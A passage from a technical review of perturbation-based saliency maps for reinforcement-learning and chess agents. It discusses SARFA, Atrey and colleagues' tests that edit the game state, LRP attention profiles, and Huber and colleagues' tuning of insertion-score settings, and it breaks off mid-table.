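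The last column shows that the scale of the Q-values is a hidden setting. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the true Q-values by ten and leaves the best action in each position unchanged. Yet the score in the second row rises from 0.39 to 0.67, and the fourth row goes from scoring above the second to scoring well below it. The fall in advantage grows tenfold in every row, so ranking the rows by that measure gives the same order as before.

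The scale also controls how much the relevance term, K, affects the score. When Q-values are close together, Δp is small compared with K, so the harmonic mean is close to 2Δp whatever K is. When Q-values are far apart, Δp can't exceed 1 but D can grow without limit, so K can become small enough to largely determine the harmonic mean.

For a chess engine, the scale depends on the unit. Engines usually report scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If one move scores a tenth of a pawn higher than another, the softmax gives it odds of about 1.1 to 1 with scores in pawns and 22,000 to 1 with scores in centipawns. *Explain Your Move* doesn't specify which unit it used.

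Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, deals with the scale openly. Engine scores have no upper limit, and engines often represent a forced checkmate by an arbitrary large number. Spinnato therefore converts a score of c centipawns into a probability that White wins:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368c))

With this choice, the same material looks less important when one side is already winning. An extra pawn raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.59 in a level position, but only from 0.86 to 0.90 if White is already five pawns ahead.

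### Players and experts

*Explain Your Move* tested the maps with 40 chess players rated between 1600 and 2000 on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength. They solved 15 puzzles, each with one correct move. For each puzzle, a player saw either no map or a map from one of three methods.

| Map | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
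| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

If every player attempted every puzzle, each condition had about 150 answers. A gain of 16 percentage points is then unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper reports no significance test and answers from the same player are not independent. The text describes the maps from Iyer and colleagues' method as marginally better than no map, but in the table, players were less than half as accurate with those maps as with no map.

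The maps explain the engine's move, which in a puzzle is the solution. A map that highlights the pieces in the tactic is therefore a hint, and a strong player could draw an equally good one without the engine. A map can also describe the engine correctly and still mislead the player. White's queen affects Stockfish's evaluation of the Bb6 position, but marking it draws attention to the wrong part of the board. The study is good evidence that SARFA's maps help people solve puzzles, but it doesn't measure the maps' fidelity to the engine. Huber and colleagues make the same objection to relying on user studies alone.

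In a second test, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and a piece counted as important if at least two of them marked it. *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020) describes the marks as what experts "actually pay attention to". SARFA matched these marks better than the two older methods did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This area is roughly the chance that a piece the experts marked gets a higher score than one they didn't.

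*Explain Your Move* used the same 100 puzzles to compare ways of combining Δp and K. It tested each term alone, then their average, geometric mean, minimum and harmonic mean. The harmonic mean agreed best with the experts. K alone and the average score irrelevant pieces too highly. A piece with no effect on any move has Δp = 0 and K = 1, so K alone gives it the top score and the average gives it 0.5.

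The geometric mean, the minimum and the harmonic mean all give such a piece zero. When K is 1, all three rank pieces by Δp, so their rankings can differ only if removing some of the pieces changes the agent's relative preferences among the other moves. The preference for the harmonic mean therefore depends on how experts treated those pieces. The result may also be partly specific to these 100 puzzles, because there was no separate set for a final test.

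Choosing a scoring rule this way favours maps that resemble expert opinion. In a puzzle, such maps may also be nearly faithful to the engine, because the solution usually depends on a forced sequence that the engine and the experts both find. If removing the knight lets Black take the bishop for free, the knight matters to the engine's choice of move and to the experts'. In a quiet position, the two choices are more likely to depend on different factors.

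In a robustness check, *Explain Your Move* removed one random piece that either the experts or SARFA had labelled unimportant, then recomputed the saliency maps. The area under the curve stayed at 0.92 in both cases. This came close to a test of fidelity, but the area under the curve again measures agreement with the experts. A more direct test would check whether Stockfish still plays the same move after losing several low-scoring pieces, and whether it changes its move after losing high-scoring ones.

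A program can compute reference explanations from the rules of chess, without experts. *Check Mate* (Mücke and Pfahler, 2022) presents 30 million positions with such explanations. In a checkmate position, a piece counts as essential if removing it ends the checkmate. Mücke and Pfahler trained a network to classify positions as checkmate, check or neither, with 99% accuracy, and compared several explanation methods with the references.

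Occlusion's correlation with the reference was about 0.95 for checkmate but close to zero for positions without check, where the reference marks every square the opponent controls. This difference probably comes from the references. The checkmate reference is itself a removal test, so removing pieces from the input of an accurate network should reproduce it. Many of the squares the opponent controls are empty, so occlusion has nothing to remove there. By Euclidean distance, which also depends on the size of the scores, a gradient-based method came closest for checkmate and occlusion was much further away. These references don't depend on human opinion, but they describe what the rules require, not how the network reaches its answer.

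### Other ways to change a position

Removing a piece is a cleaner change than blurring, but it isn't a small one. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, argue that perturbation-based maps are not viable for chess because moving or removing even one piece usually changes the nature of the position. For example, if the white queen is removed, Stockfish is playing a lost game, or at least a very different one.

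Hammersborg and Strümke instead train a copy of the chess network together with a second network that hides as many pieces as possible. The copy can't use a piece it never receives, so the map is guaranteed to cover everything the copy uses. But the copy can learn to guess what is missing. In one checkmate puzzle, the king under attack got a low score, apparently because it stood where kings often stand, and its score rose when they moved it to a less usual square. They concede that the copy seems to learn "somewhat adversarial representations". The guarantee also applies only to the copy, not to the original network.

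*Explain Your Move* lists three limits of its approach. The method can't score an empty square, just as the blur can't score empty space. It can't score the king, because a position without a king is illegal. And it removes pieces one at a time, so it misses cases where one piece can stand in for another. If two knights protect b6, removing either one leaves the bishop safe, and both may score zero even though White needs one of them.

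Later work, including the conference paper *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021), has adapted the maps to chess. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* adapts LIME and moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, so it can score the king. It performed about as well as existing methods on 102 puzzles. However, the king's score depends on where the king is moved.

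Adding pieces makes it possible to test empty squares. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) generates altered positions by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving any other piece, which gives a few hundred candidates for a typical position. It discards illegal positions, then filters the rest using the chess network Leela and a weaker model. One filter rejects a change if it lowers the weaker model's log odds for the original best move by more than 0.2. This removes changes whose effect on that move is obvious to a weak player. The filtering adds more settings to choose, and the paper calls its exact cutoffs "somewhat arbitrary".

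Spinnato addresses the third limit with SHAP, which removes pieces in many combinations to estimate Shapley values. Each of the two knights would then get half the credit for protecting b6. In one position, a white pawn helped Black, because White could give checkmate in several of the altered positions that lacked it. SARFA scores range from 0 to 1, so they can't show that a piece helps the opponent.

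This approach requires a larger set of artificial positions. Spinnato keeps both kings on the board, and if removing pieces produces an illegal position, the method gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, the method scores it as a draw. Switching the side to move can change an evaluation as much as removing a piece, so part of a piece's score may come from the switch. The number of combinations also doubles with each piece, and Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings. The scores explain the engine's evaluation of the position, not its choice of move, so White's queen would again be salient.

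### Changing one property of an object

Removing a piece takes away its type, colour and position together. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, changed individual properties instead. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent repeatedly chose one of four quadrants to attack. The agent's input had separate layers for properties such as health, object type and friend or enemy, so they could edit one property without changing the others.

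They used five perturbations: removing a tank, switching an object between friend and enemy, switching it between big and small, switching it between city and fort, and changing its health by 30%. Each produced its own map. A bright fort in the friend/enemy map means the agent's estimate depends on whose fort it is, which is much more specific than learning that the fort matters.

Most of these edits produce objects that could occur in the game. Removing a tank may not, because the edit as described clears only the tank layer, which could leave an object with health but no type.

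The agent also learned separate Q-values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or destroying a city. Anderson and colleagues made maps for each type, so a map could show, for example, what affected the expected penalty for hitting a friend. This allows a much finer choice of output than SARFA does, but with five perturbations it produces 30 maps for every action.

To make the maps comparable, they divided each kind by the highest value it reached across 16,855 episodes. A bright area in the health map is therefore bright only relative to other health maps, and can't show that health matters as much as friend or enemy status. The choice of 30% also has no equivalent in the other four perturbations.

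They tested the explanations on 124 people without training in AI, who saw saliency maps, bars showing the expected reward of each type, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before seeing what it did. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. These questions come closer to measuring fidelity than the chess puzzles do, because the right answer is what the agent does, even when a better move exists.

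People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Saliency maps alone had a weaker effect, which was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). Predictions varied greatly between decisions, and at three of the 14, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to too much information. People can therefore predict poorly from an accurate map if they find it hard to use.

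## Testing maps by changing the game itself

Blurring the ball changes the picture an agent receives but leaves the ball in the game. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) instead changed the game itself by moving bricks and enemies and changing the score. They then checked whether the saliency maps changed as a reader of the original maps would expect.

### Where an intervention enters

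Atrey and colleagues describe the agent and its game as a causal chain:

game state → pixels → logits → action → behaviour over many steps

The game state is the set of variables the program stores, such as the position of the ball. A rendering function turns this state into a picture. A saliency method intervenes on the pixels, so the picture no longer depends on the game state alone and may be one the rendering function would never produce. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change.

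| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise that a person can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the agent |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention unintentionally changes more than its target. Whether the label applies depends on the claim being tested. For example, sliding a tunnel sideways in Breakout preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball.

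Blurs and masks distort the picture the network receives without changing anything in the game, whatever the patch size, blur width or replacement value. Some settings may still produce a picture that the game could have drawn. For example, a black patch over the ball in Pong leaves a frame much like one between rallies. A network without memory responds the same way to a given picture however it was produced, and Atrey and colleagues accept that researchers could reproduce their Breakout changes by editing pixels. The main advantage of changing the game's state is that play continues from the changed state, so researchers can measure what the agent does next and how many points it scores.

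In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) compute object saliency by painting over one object at a time in the background colour and measuring how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a small picture of each object across the frame and looks for close matches. This is a borderline case of changing the game, because the game state stays the same but the new picture may match a state in which the object is absent. The method has no patch size or stride to set, but someone has to supply the templates, and anything without a template can't receive a score.

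Iyer and colleagues keep the sign of the score. They call an object "good" if removing it lowers the Q-value and "bad" if removing it raises the Q-value. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same interpretation. This interpretation assumes that the Q-value for the painted frame is meaningful. It also combines several effects into one number. For example, removing a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man takes away points but makes the level look closer to completion.

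Forty people took part in a test of the maps. Participants judged whether a set of maps came from the video they had just seen, and were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw maps were right 58.0% of the time and those who saw screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The gap between the groups varied widely from trial to trial. In one trial, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets. In another, the screenshot group did better.

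### From a map to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed 90 papers to see how researchers use saliency maps. In 11 of them, they found a total of 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps. Every claim treats a salient area as something the agent focuses on, and 40 of them explain the agent's behaviour. Further experiments support only three (7%) of the claims.

The claims are unevenly spread across the papers. Yang and colleagues (2018) made 17 of the 46, and Greydanus and colleagues made 8 of the 11 that rest on perturbation-based maps. The three tested claims come from 2 of the 11 papers, so the share of papers with a test is also low. One test needed only a small change to the game. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet next to the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

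Some of the other claims would be hard to test at all. One says that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could show otherwise. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a template:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel claim in Breakout, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly complete tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. To test such a claim, a researcher changes the game state in a way that preserves the concept and checks whether the saliency pattern persists. Atrey and colleagues reason that the trained network doesn't change, so the relationship between what it has learned and what is salient should hold in the new state.

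That assumption is demanding because a saliency score describes one output in one frame. An agent might recognise every tunnel even if its logits depend on the tunnel only when the ball is about to reach the paddle. A change in saliency is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than a failure to show behaviour B.

### Tunnels, scores and enemies

The experiments used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose full state researchers can edit. The agents were actor-critic networks without memory, trained for 40 million iterations. Atrey and colleagues compared gradient, blur and object maps, but not different settings of the same method.

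Their Breakout experiment tested the popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels by sliding the wall of bricks sideways with its tunnel intact. The tunnel became less salient when moved left and more salient when moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still wasn't a mirror image of the original. They concluded that the tunnel's saliency depends heavily on its location. Blur width probably doesn't explain this, because blurring removes about the same contrast from the tunnel wherever it is. But they measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent may still aim at the relocated tunnel.

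The next experiment also measured behaviour. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, possibly because the agent used the score to track its progress along its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded reward and saliency over 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency.

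| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200, changed every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four changes affected the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to the original. For the object maps, even the highest correlation explains less than 8% of the variance. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as insignificant, although the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are probably too low, because successive steps of a game aren't independent. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero and froze the reward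 after a death, which could create some correlation by itself.

They conclude that saliency alone doesn't determine how an agent will behave. The experiment does support the maps in one respect, because they marked the score as important and changing the score did change how well the agent played. But it is evidence against using the amount of saliency to predict how much harm a particular change will do. Saliency measures the effect of hiding the displayed score, and that effect can be equally large whether the displayed score is right or wrong. The choice of which output to explain may matter too. As Huber and colleagues point out for Pac-Man, the displayed score is a good indicator of the state value, so a map can mark it even if the agent doesn't need it to choose an action.

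The falling score also shows that changing the game state can still produce out-of-distribution inputs. ToyBox draws the number correctly, but the score doesn't count down in normal play.

The last experiment tested whether enemies in Amidar were more salient when close to the player, as Atrey and colleagues had thought from watching the maps. If so, the agent might have learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They first compared distance and object saliency for five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. Only two of the five relationships were significant, and they had opposite signs. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The slopes lay between −0.033 and 0.013, and none was close to significant (p from 0.47 to 0.97).

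The results for the blur maps are less clear, although the paper reports no correlation for them either. In ordinary play, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when nearer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 and very low p-values. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the slope was significant only for the enemy with the most data (p = 0.01). The width of the mask may explain part of this pattern. With the standard deviation of 5 pixels that Greydanus and colleagues used, a blur centred on a nearby enemy also affects the player's character, so the enemy's score includes some of the player's saliency. Repeating the measurement with a narrower mask would test this explanation.

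### Faulty maps and faulty readings

Huber and colleagues object that when a claim fails this kind of test, the map may have misrepresented the agent, or the person who formed the claim may have misread an accurate map. They also point out that forming and checking each claim by hand takes a lot of work.

The objection is sound, and it applies differently to each experiment. For enemy distance, the error was mainly the reader's, because the object maps showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. In Breakout, each map could be accurate for its own frame. The error would then lie in generalising from one tunnel to all tunnels, because an agent that had mostly seen tunnels in one place might respond differently to a tunnel elsewhere. The Amidar maps correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score. Atrey and colleagues set out to test the practice of drawing conclusions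 from maps, and the three experiments show that people do this unreliably. They do not show that any map was unfaithful to the network.

A Pong example separates the two kinds of error more clearly. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the importance maps of a DQN agent marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball past its opponent. The agent easily beat that opponent in the normal game, but it couldn't return the ball once the opponent was hidden. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents use the paddle's position to estimate the ball's height. The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle, but a human viewer would probably misunderstand why it mattered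 to the agent.

Hiding the opponent produces an unfamiliar picture, which could explain some of the failure. Blüml and colleagues describe a subtler change, called LazyEnemy, in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. Each frame still contains the usual objects, but the opponent's position no longer indicates the ball's. They make such changes by overwriting the memory of the original Atari game. *HackAtari* (2024) describes doing this either at every step or when the game resets.

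An agent may also do worse because the altered game is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore concentrated on changes that should make games easier or leave their difficulty unchanged, and had 128 people each play one of 15 games and a variation of it. People adapted far better than the agents, all of which did significantly worse across the variations as a whole, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' drop in performance. The comparison doesn't show whether the agents relied on a shortcut or were sensitive to unfamiliar pictures in general.

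Researchers can use the same approach to look for errors in the map. If a map gives an object a low score in a frame, but moving the object to another ordinary position changes the agent's action, the map has missed something that matters in the game. If a high-scoring object affects the action, but not in the way the reader expected, the reader has misinterpreted the map. Neither result shows which internal variables carry the information. Finding them requires interventions inside the network.

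Atrey and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The concepts an agent uses may differ from the variables that define the game, so a claim about tunnels or enemies may not correspond to anything in the network. ToyBox gives researchers unusually full control, and similar tests take more work in environments they can't edit. The agents they tested had no memory, and they expect repeated interventions to work poorly on recurrent agents, which can memorise what they have seen. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied were recurrent, so if a researcher moved the ball, their memory would conflict with what is on screen. Letting the agent play for a while before measuring would reduce the conflict, but by then the game may no longer be in the state being tested.

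### Saliency as a measure of learning

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are exploratory tools that can suggest hypotheses but not establish explanations. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite the 7% figure and try to make the maps more dependable. They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average the result over a set of frames, and track each object's share during training. They call these shares "attention", although none of the agents has an attention mechanism.

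Their main saliency method isn't perturbation-based. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's output and passes it backwards, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it. Beylier and colleagues do this in two stages. They find the relevance Rₖ of each neuron k in the last hidden layer, keep the neurons that account for 90% of the total, and trace each of those back to the pixels. An object's score is then:

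h(object) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ × (relevance of the object's pixels to neuron k)

They use 50 frames for each environment. For the Atari games and their own version of Pong, the propagation rule passes back only positive contributions (α = 1, β = 0). In the first layer, a different rule divides relevance according to the squared weights.

In Breakout, two value-based algorithms, DQN and its variant QR-DQN, ended training with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, had about 20%. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, the value-based agents lost almost all their reward, but the actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall, which involved a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents. Atrey and colleagues called for this kind of test, which here confirmed a difference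 between agents that the saliency measurements had suggested.

A second test used Pong with two balls. Beylier and colleagues trained agents under different reward rules and then gave them 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention. This was also true of agents trained with the balls' colours swapped.

These comparisons are more reliable than the percentages themselves. An object's score is a sum over its pixels, so a large object can score highly because of its size. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball, it received more attention even before training began. So 60 per cent on the bricks doesn't mean that the bricks matter more to DQN than everything else combined. The gap between DQN and A2C is more informative, because both received the same frames. Because the frames are fixed, any change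 in the profile during training must come from the network's weights.

Beylier and colleagues varied the number of frames from 5 to 200 and the 90% threshold from 10% to 100%. They found that the number of frames changed the values but not the overall pattern. They did not vary the LRP rules, even though Huber and colleagues report that, in earlier tests on image classifiers, some propagation methods were largely independent of the network's parameters. They preferred LRP because it gave sharper maps and placed more of its relevance on objects, which makes maps easier to read but isn't evidence of fidelity.

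Beylier and colleagues repeated the main Atari and Pong analyses with three other methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over 20 noisy copies of the input) and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues. All three also showed DQN's and QR-DQN's strong emphasis on bricks, so this result isn't specific to LRP. The amounts differed, however. In the custom Pong game, the three alternatives placed more than 60% of their saliency on the background and gave more weight to the agent's displayed score than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the paddle may spread to the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen.

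For the blur maps, that explanation depends on the mask variance, which they left at 25. At that value, the saliency of a small object spreads over its surroundings. They also measured the total squared change in the 512 units of the last hidden layer instead of in the logits. That total counts every unit equally, including units with little influence on the agent's choice of action. In A2C and PPO, the actor and the critic share this layer, so the profile mixes what the agent uses to choose an action with what it uses to estimate the state value.

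## A search over 4,918 settings for Atari agents

Editing the game to test claims takes too much manual work when there are thousands of settings to compare, so Huber and colleagues used a score that a computer can calculate for any map. They argue that researchers who adjust settings until the maps look reasonable may end up with maps that convince people but don't match the agent's reasoning. They therefore tested 4,918 combinations of settings for five methods: occlusion, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME.

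The agents were DQNs trained on Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man. Huber and colleagues chose these games because DQNs play the first two very well and the last two badly. They tuned the settings only for the insertion score. They also ran sanity checks, but they think these can only identify methods that don't work at all, not rank the ones that do.

### The insertion score

The insertion score measures how quickly an agent's output recovers when a map decides which pixels come back first. For an input of 84 by 84 pixels, the calculation has four steps:

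1. Replace every pixel, so that nothing of the original input is left.
2. Restore the 84 most salient pixels (1.2% of the input), run the agent, and record its output for the action that the map explains.
3. Restore the next 84 pixels and run the agent again, until the whole input is back after 84 rounds.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels restored, and calculate the area under the curve.

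If the pixels that most affect the output rank first in the map, the output rises early and the area under its curve is large. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same saliency, so Huber and colleagues restored the pixels within each superpixel in random order.

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the score for image classifiers, where the output is the probability of a label. According to DEEL-AI's documentation, the score's meaning depends on which output it tracks. The area can't exceed 1 when the output is a probability, but Q-values aren't limited to 1, and a half-restored frame can have a much higher Q-value than the complete one.

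This creates a problem with threats, such as a ghost close to Pac-Man that lowers the Q-value of the agent's chosen move. If a map ranks the ghost first, the ghost is restored early and the Q-value stays low, whereas ranking it last keeps the Q-value high for most of the curve and gives a larger area, even though the ghost matters to the agent. Occlusion ranks the ghost last because its scores are signed, while the blur method may rank it near the top because its scores are squared. The insertion metric can therefore give occlusion a higher score than the blur method for reasons unrelated to how well they find the inputs that matter.

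The deletion score instead starts from the complete frame and hides the most salient pixels first, so a good map makes the output fall quickly. *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* used deletion to compare maps of a DQN playing Breakout. Huber and colleagues left deletion out because they felt it was too similar to the way perturbation-based methods create their maps. With one-pixel patches, for example, occlusion ranks pixels by how far the Q-value falls when each one is hidden, and the deletion score then hides them in that order.

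Insertion tests a pixel while most of the frame is missing, so it can detect dependence that occlusion misses. If two objects give the agent the same information, occlusion may mark neither, as with the two knights that protect b6. Restoring either object to an empty frame raises the output, so a map that ranks both last has a smaller area under its insertion curve. But insertion isn't fully independent of the maps either, because a map and its test can use the same replacement value.

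### Two replacements and two outputs

Huber and colleagues used two replacement values, black and random noise. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so a black frame resembles a game with its objects deleted. For noise, they set each pixel to a random value between 0 and 1. Noise had worked well for Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who also found that the replacement value strongly affects the results of such tests. Neither starting frame is normal play, and noise is much further from it than black. In image classification, *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) found that such distribution shifts affect how the insertion score ranks methods.

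They also recorded two outputs, the Q-value of the explained action and its advantage. The Q-value shows how well the map identifies what the agent's estimate of the state value depends on, and the advantage shows how well it identifies what the choice of action depends on. Combining the two replacements with the two outputs gives four variants of the score. Recording both outputs takes almost no extra computation, because the network returns all its Q-values in a single query.

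### Normalising the curves

Q-values vary greatly between states. For the Pac-Man agent, Huber and colleagues saw values of around 1 in some states and around 50 in others, so a plain average of the areas would mostly reflect the states with high values. They compared three ways of treating an output x, where t is the output for the original frame and b is the output for the fully hidden one:

- leave x as it is
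- divide by the original output: x / t
- rescale fully, so that every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1: (x − b) / (t − b)

They used 28 versions of occlusion for the test, with patches of 4 to 10 pixels, in black or grey, and with or without a softmax on the Q-values. For each version, they calculated the areas on 1,000 Pac-Man states with both replacement values and took the standard deviation of the resulting 2,000 areas. The table gives the lowest and highest standard deviation among the 28 versions.

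| Treatment of the output | Q-value: lowest | Q-value: highest | Advantage: lowest | Advantage: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 10.17 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Divided by original output | 1.14 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 3.78 |
| Fully rescaled | 10.33 | 48.56 | 9.45 | 165.20 |

They chose the treatment with the lowest spread for each output, so they divided Q-values by the original output and left advantages unchanged.

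Full rescaling did worst. Huber and colleagues attribute this to states where the agent gives the fully hidden frame a higher value than the original. The denominator t − b is then negative, which turns the curve upside down. In this invented example, the original frame has a Q-value of 4 and the black frame has one of 6. Two maps restore the frame in four rounds.

| Map | Q-value from fully hidden to fully restored | Area after dividing by t | Area after full rescaling |
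|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 8, 7, 5, 4 | 1.56 | −0.13 |
| B | 6, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 1.19 | 0.63 |

Map A keeps the Q-value higher throughout, and it wins if the outputs are divided by t. Full rescaling reverses the ranking.

A denominator close to zero probably also contributes to the spread of 165, which is too large for inversion alone to explain. If the original frame has a Q-value of 4 and the hidden one has a Q-value of 3.9, full rescaling turns an output of 8 into 41. The same problem may explain why division increased the spread for advantages. When all actions are about equally good, the advantage of the best one is close to zero, and dividing by it enlarges the whole curve.

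Full rescaling was clearly a bad choice, but low spread is a weak reason for preferring one of the other two. Tomsett and colleagues suggested that a low standard deviation is an early sign of a reliable score, but standard deviation depends on the unit of measurement. Dividing every Q-value by 5 would cut the spread to a fifth without making the score more reliable, and the observed reduction, from 5.16 to 1.14, is about that size. A score that gave every map the same area would have no spread, but it couldn't tell the maps apart. Some of the spread also reflects real differences between states and between the effects of black and noise.

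A better argument for dividing Q-values by the original output is that it stops a few high-value states from dominating the average. Division also preserves the ranking of maps within each state, as long as the original output is positive. A direct test of reliability would split the states into two halves and check whether the 28 versions rank in the same order in both.

### Ten states in place of a thousand

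Huber and colleagues planned to compare the tuned methods on 1,000 states from each game. Running the search on that many states would have required 4.9 million maps, or 171 days of computing at three seconds per map. With 10 states, it would have taken 41 hours at the same rate.

They compared 22 candidate sets of 10 states. They drew ten sets at random and picked the others with variants of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that summarises an agent's policy by selecting important states that are not too similar. Two variants were new. One combined the five most important states with the five least important, and the other sorted all 1,000 states by importance and took every hundredth.

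Ranking the same 28 versions of occlusion on all 1,000 Pac-Man states and then on each set of 10 states showed which set best represented the full stream. The best set came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a strict diversity requirement.

| Output | Spearman correlation with the full ranking | Kendall correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Q-value | 0.95 | 0.81 |

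If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.85 means that the small set and the full stream put about 92% of all pairs of settings in the same order. When the diversity requirement was loose, the states from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did worse than random ones. The best results came when the requirement was so strict that the algorithm could only just find 10 states.

These correlations probably overstate how well the 10 states worked in the search itself. They belong to the best of 22 candidates, which may have come out ahead partly by luck. Huber and colleagues also checked the states only on occlusion with patches of 4 to 10 pixels, because those maps are quick to compute. The search also covered four other methods and patches of 1 to 3 pixels, where the best settings turned out to be. The check didn't test whether the same 10 states rank RISE masks or LIME segments correctly.

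The final 10 states probably all came from Pac-Man, although the published paper doesn't name the game. The only comparison of candidate sets used Pac-Man, and Huber and colleagues report running each combination on 10 states, not 10 per game. In an earlier preprint, they tuned on five Pac-Man frames and wrote that they used one game to save time. They expected the best settings to differ between games, but thought the comparison was still representative because every method went through the same tuning process.

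Huber and colleagues also took the tuning states from the stream that they later used for evaluation, explaining that reinforcement learning has no ready-made validation set. Only 10 of the 1,000 states overlap directly, although neighbouring frames can be almost identical. Less obviously, they chose those 10 states because results on them agreed with results on the whole evaluation stream. Recording a second stream of play from different starting conditions would have avoided both problems with little extra work. If all 10 states came from Pac-Man, the other three games have no such overlap, but then nobody tuned the settings for those games.

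### One score per setting

Each setting had four average areas, one per variant. Huber and colleagues first averaged the areas for black and noise, which left one number for the Q-value and one for the advantage. They then standardised each number and added the two:

score = (x_Q − μ_Q) / σ_Q + (x_A − μ_A) / σ_A

Here x_Q and x_A are the setting's average areas for the Q-value and the advantage, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the settings in the comparison. A score of 0 is average, and a negative score is below average.

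The scores can't be compared across methods. Huber and colleagues list scores for all ten radii of the blur method, and the ten scores add up to exactly zero, so they must have standardised the blur results separately. The best occlusion setting scored 6.76 and the best blur setting 3.08, but each score only shows how far that setting stood above the average for its own method. Comparing the two methods requires the original areas.

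The sum is a compromise, because the best map of the agent's state value may not be the best map of its choice of action. For the blur radius, though, the radii that worked well for the Q-value mostly worked well for the advantage too. The variance of a sum of two standardised quantities is 2 + 2r, where r is their correlation. The variance of the ten scores is 3.67, so r is about 0.84.

Other settings may involve more of a conflict between the advantage and the Q-value. For example, applying a softmax before making the map removes anything that raises all Q-values equally, which should help with the advantage and hurt with the Q-value. For one-pixel black patches, adding a softmax cut the score from 6.76 to 3.42, but we can't tell from the combined score whether it hurt the results for both outputs or only one.

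Huber and colleagues also didn't standardise the areas for black and noise before averaging them, so whichever replacement produced larger differences between settings had more influence on the result. The settings chosen for occlusion and SARFA both used black and did poorly in the noise variants of the final benchmark, so for these methods the search had found specialised settings instead of a compromise.

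### The ranges and the results

The search covered the following ranges. The last column multiplies them out.

| Method | Settings tested | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
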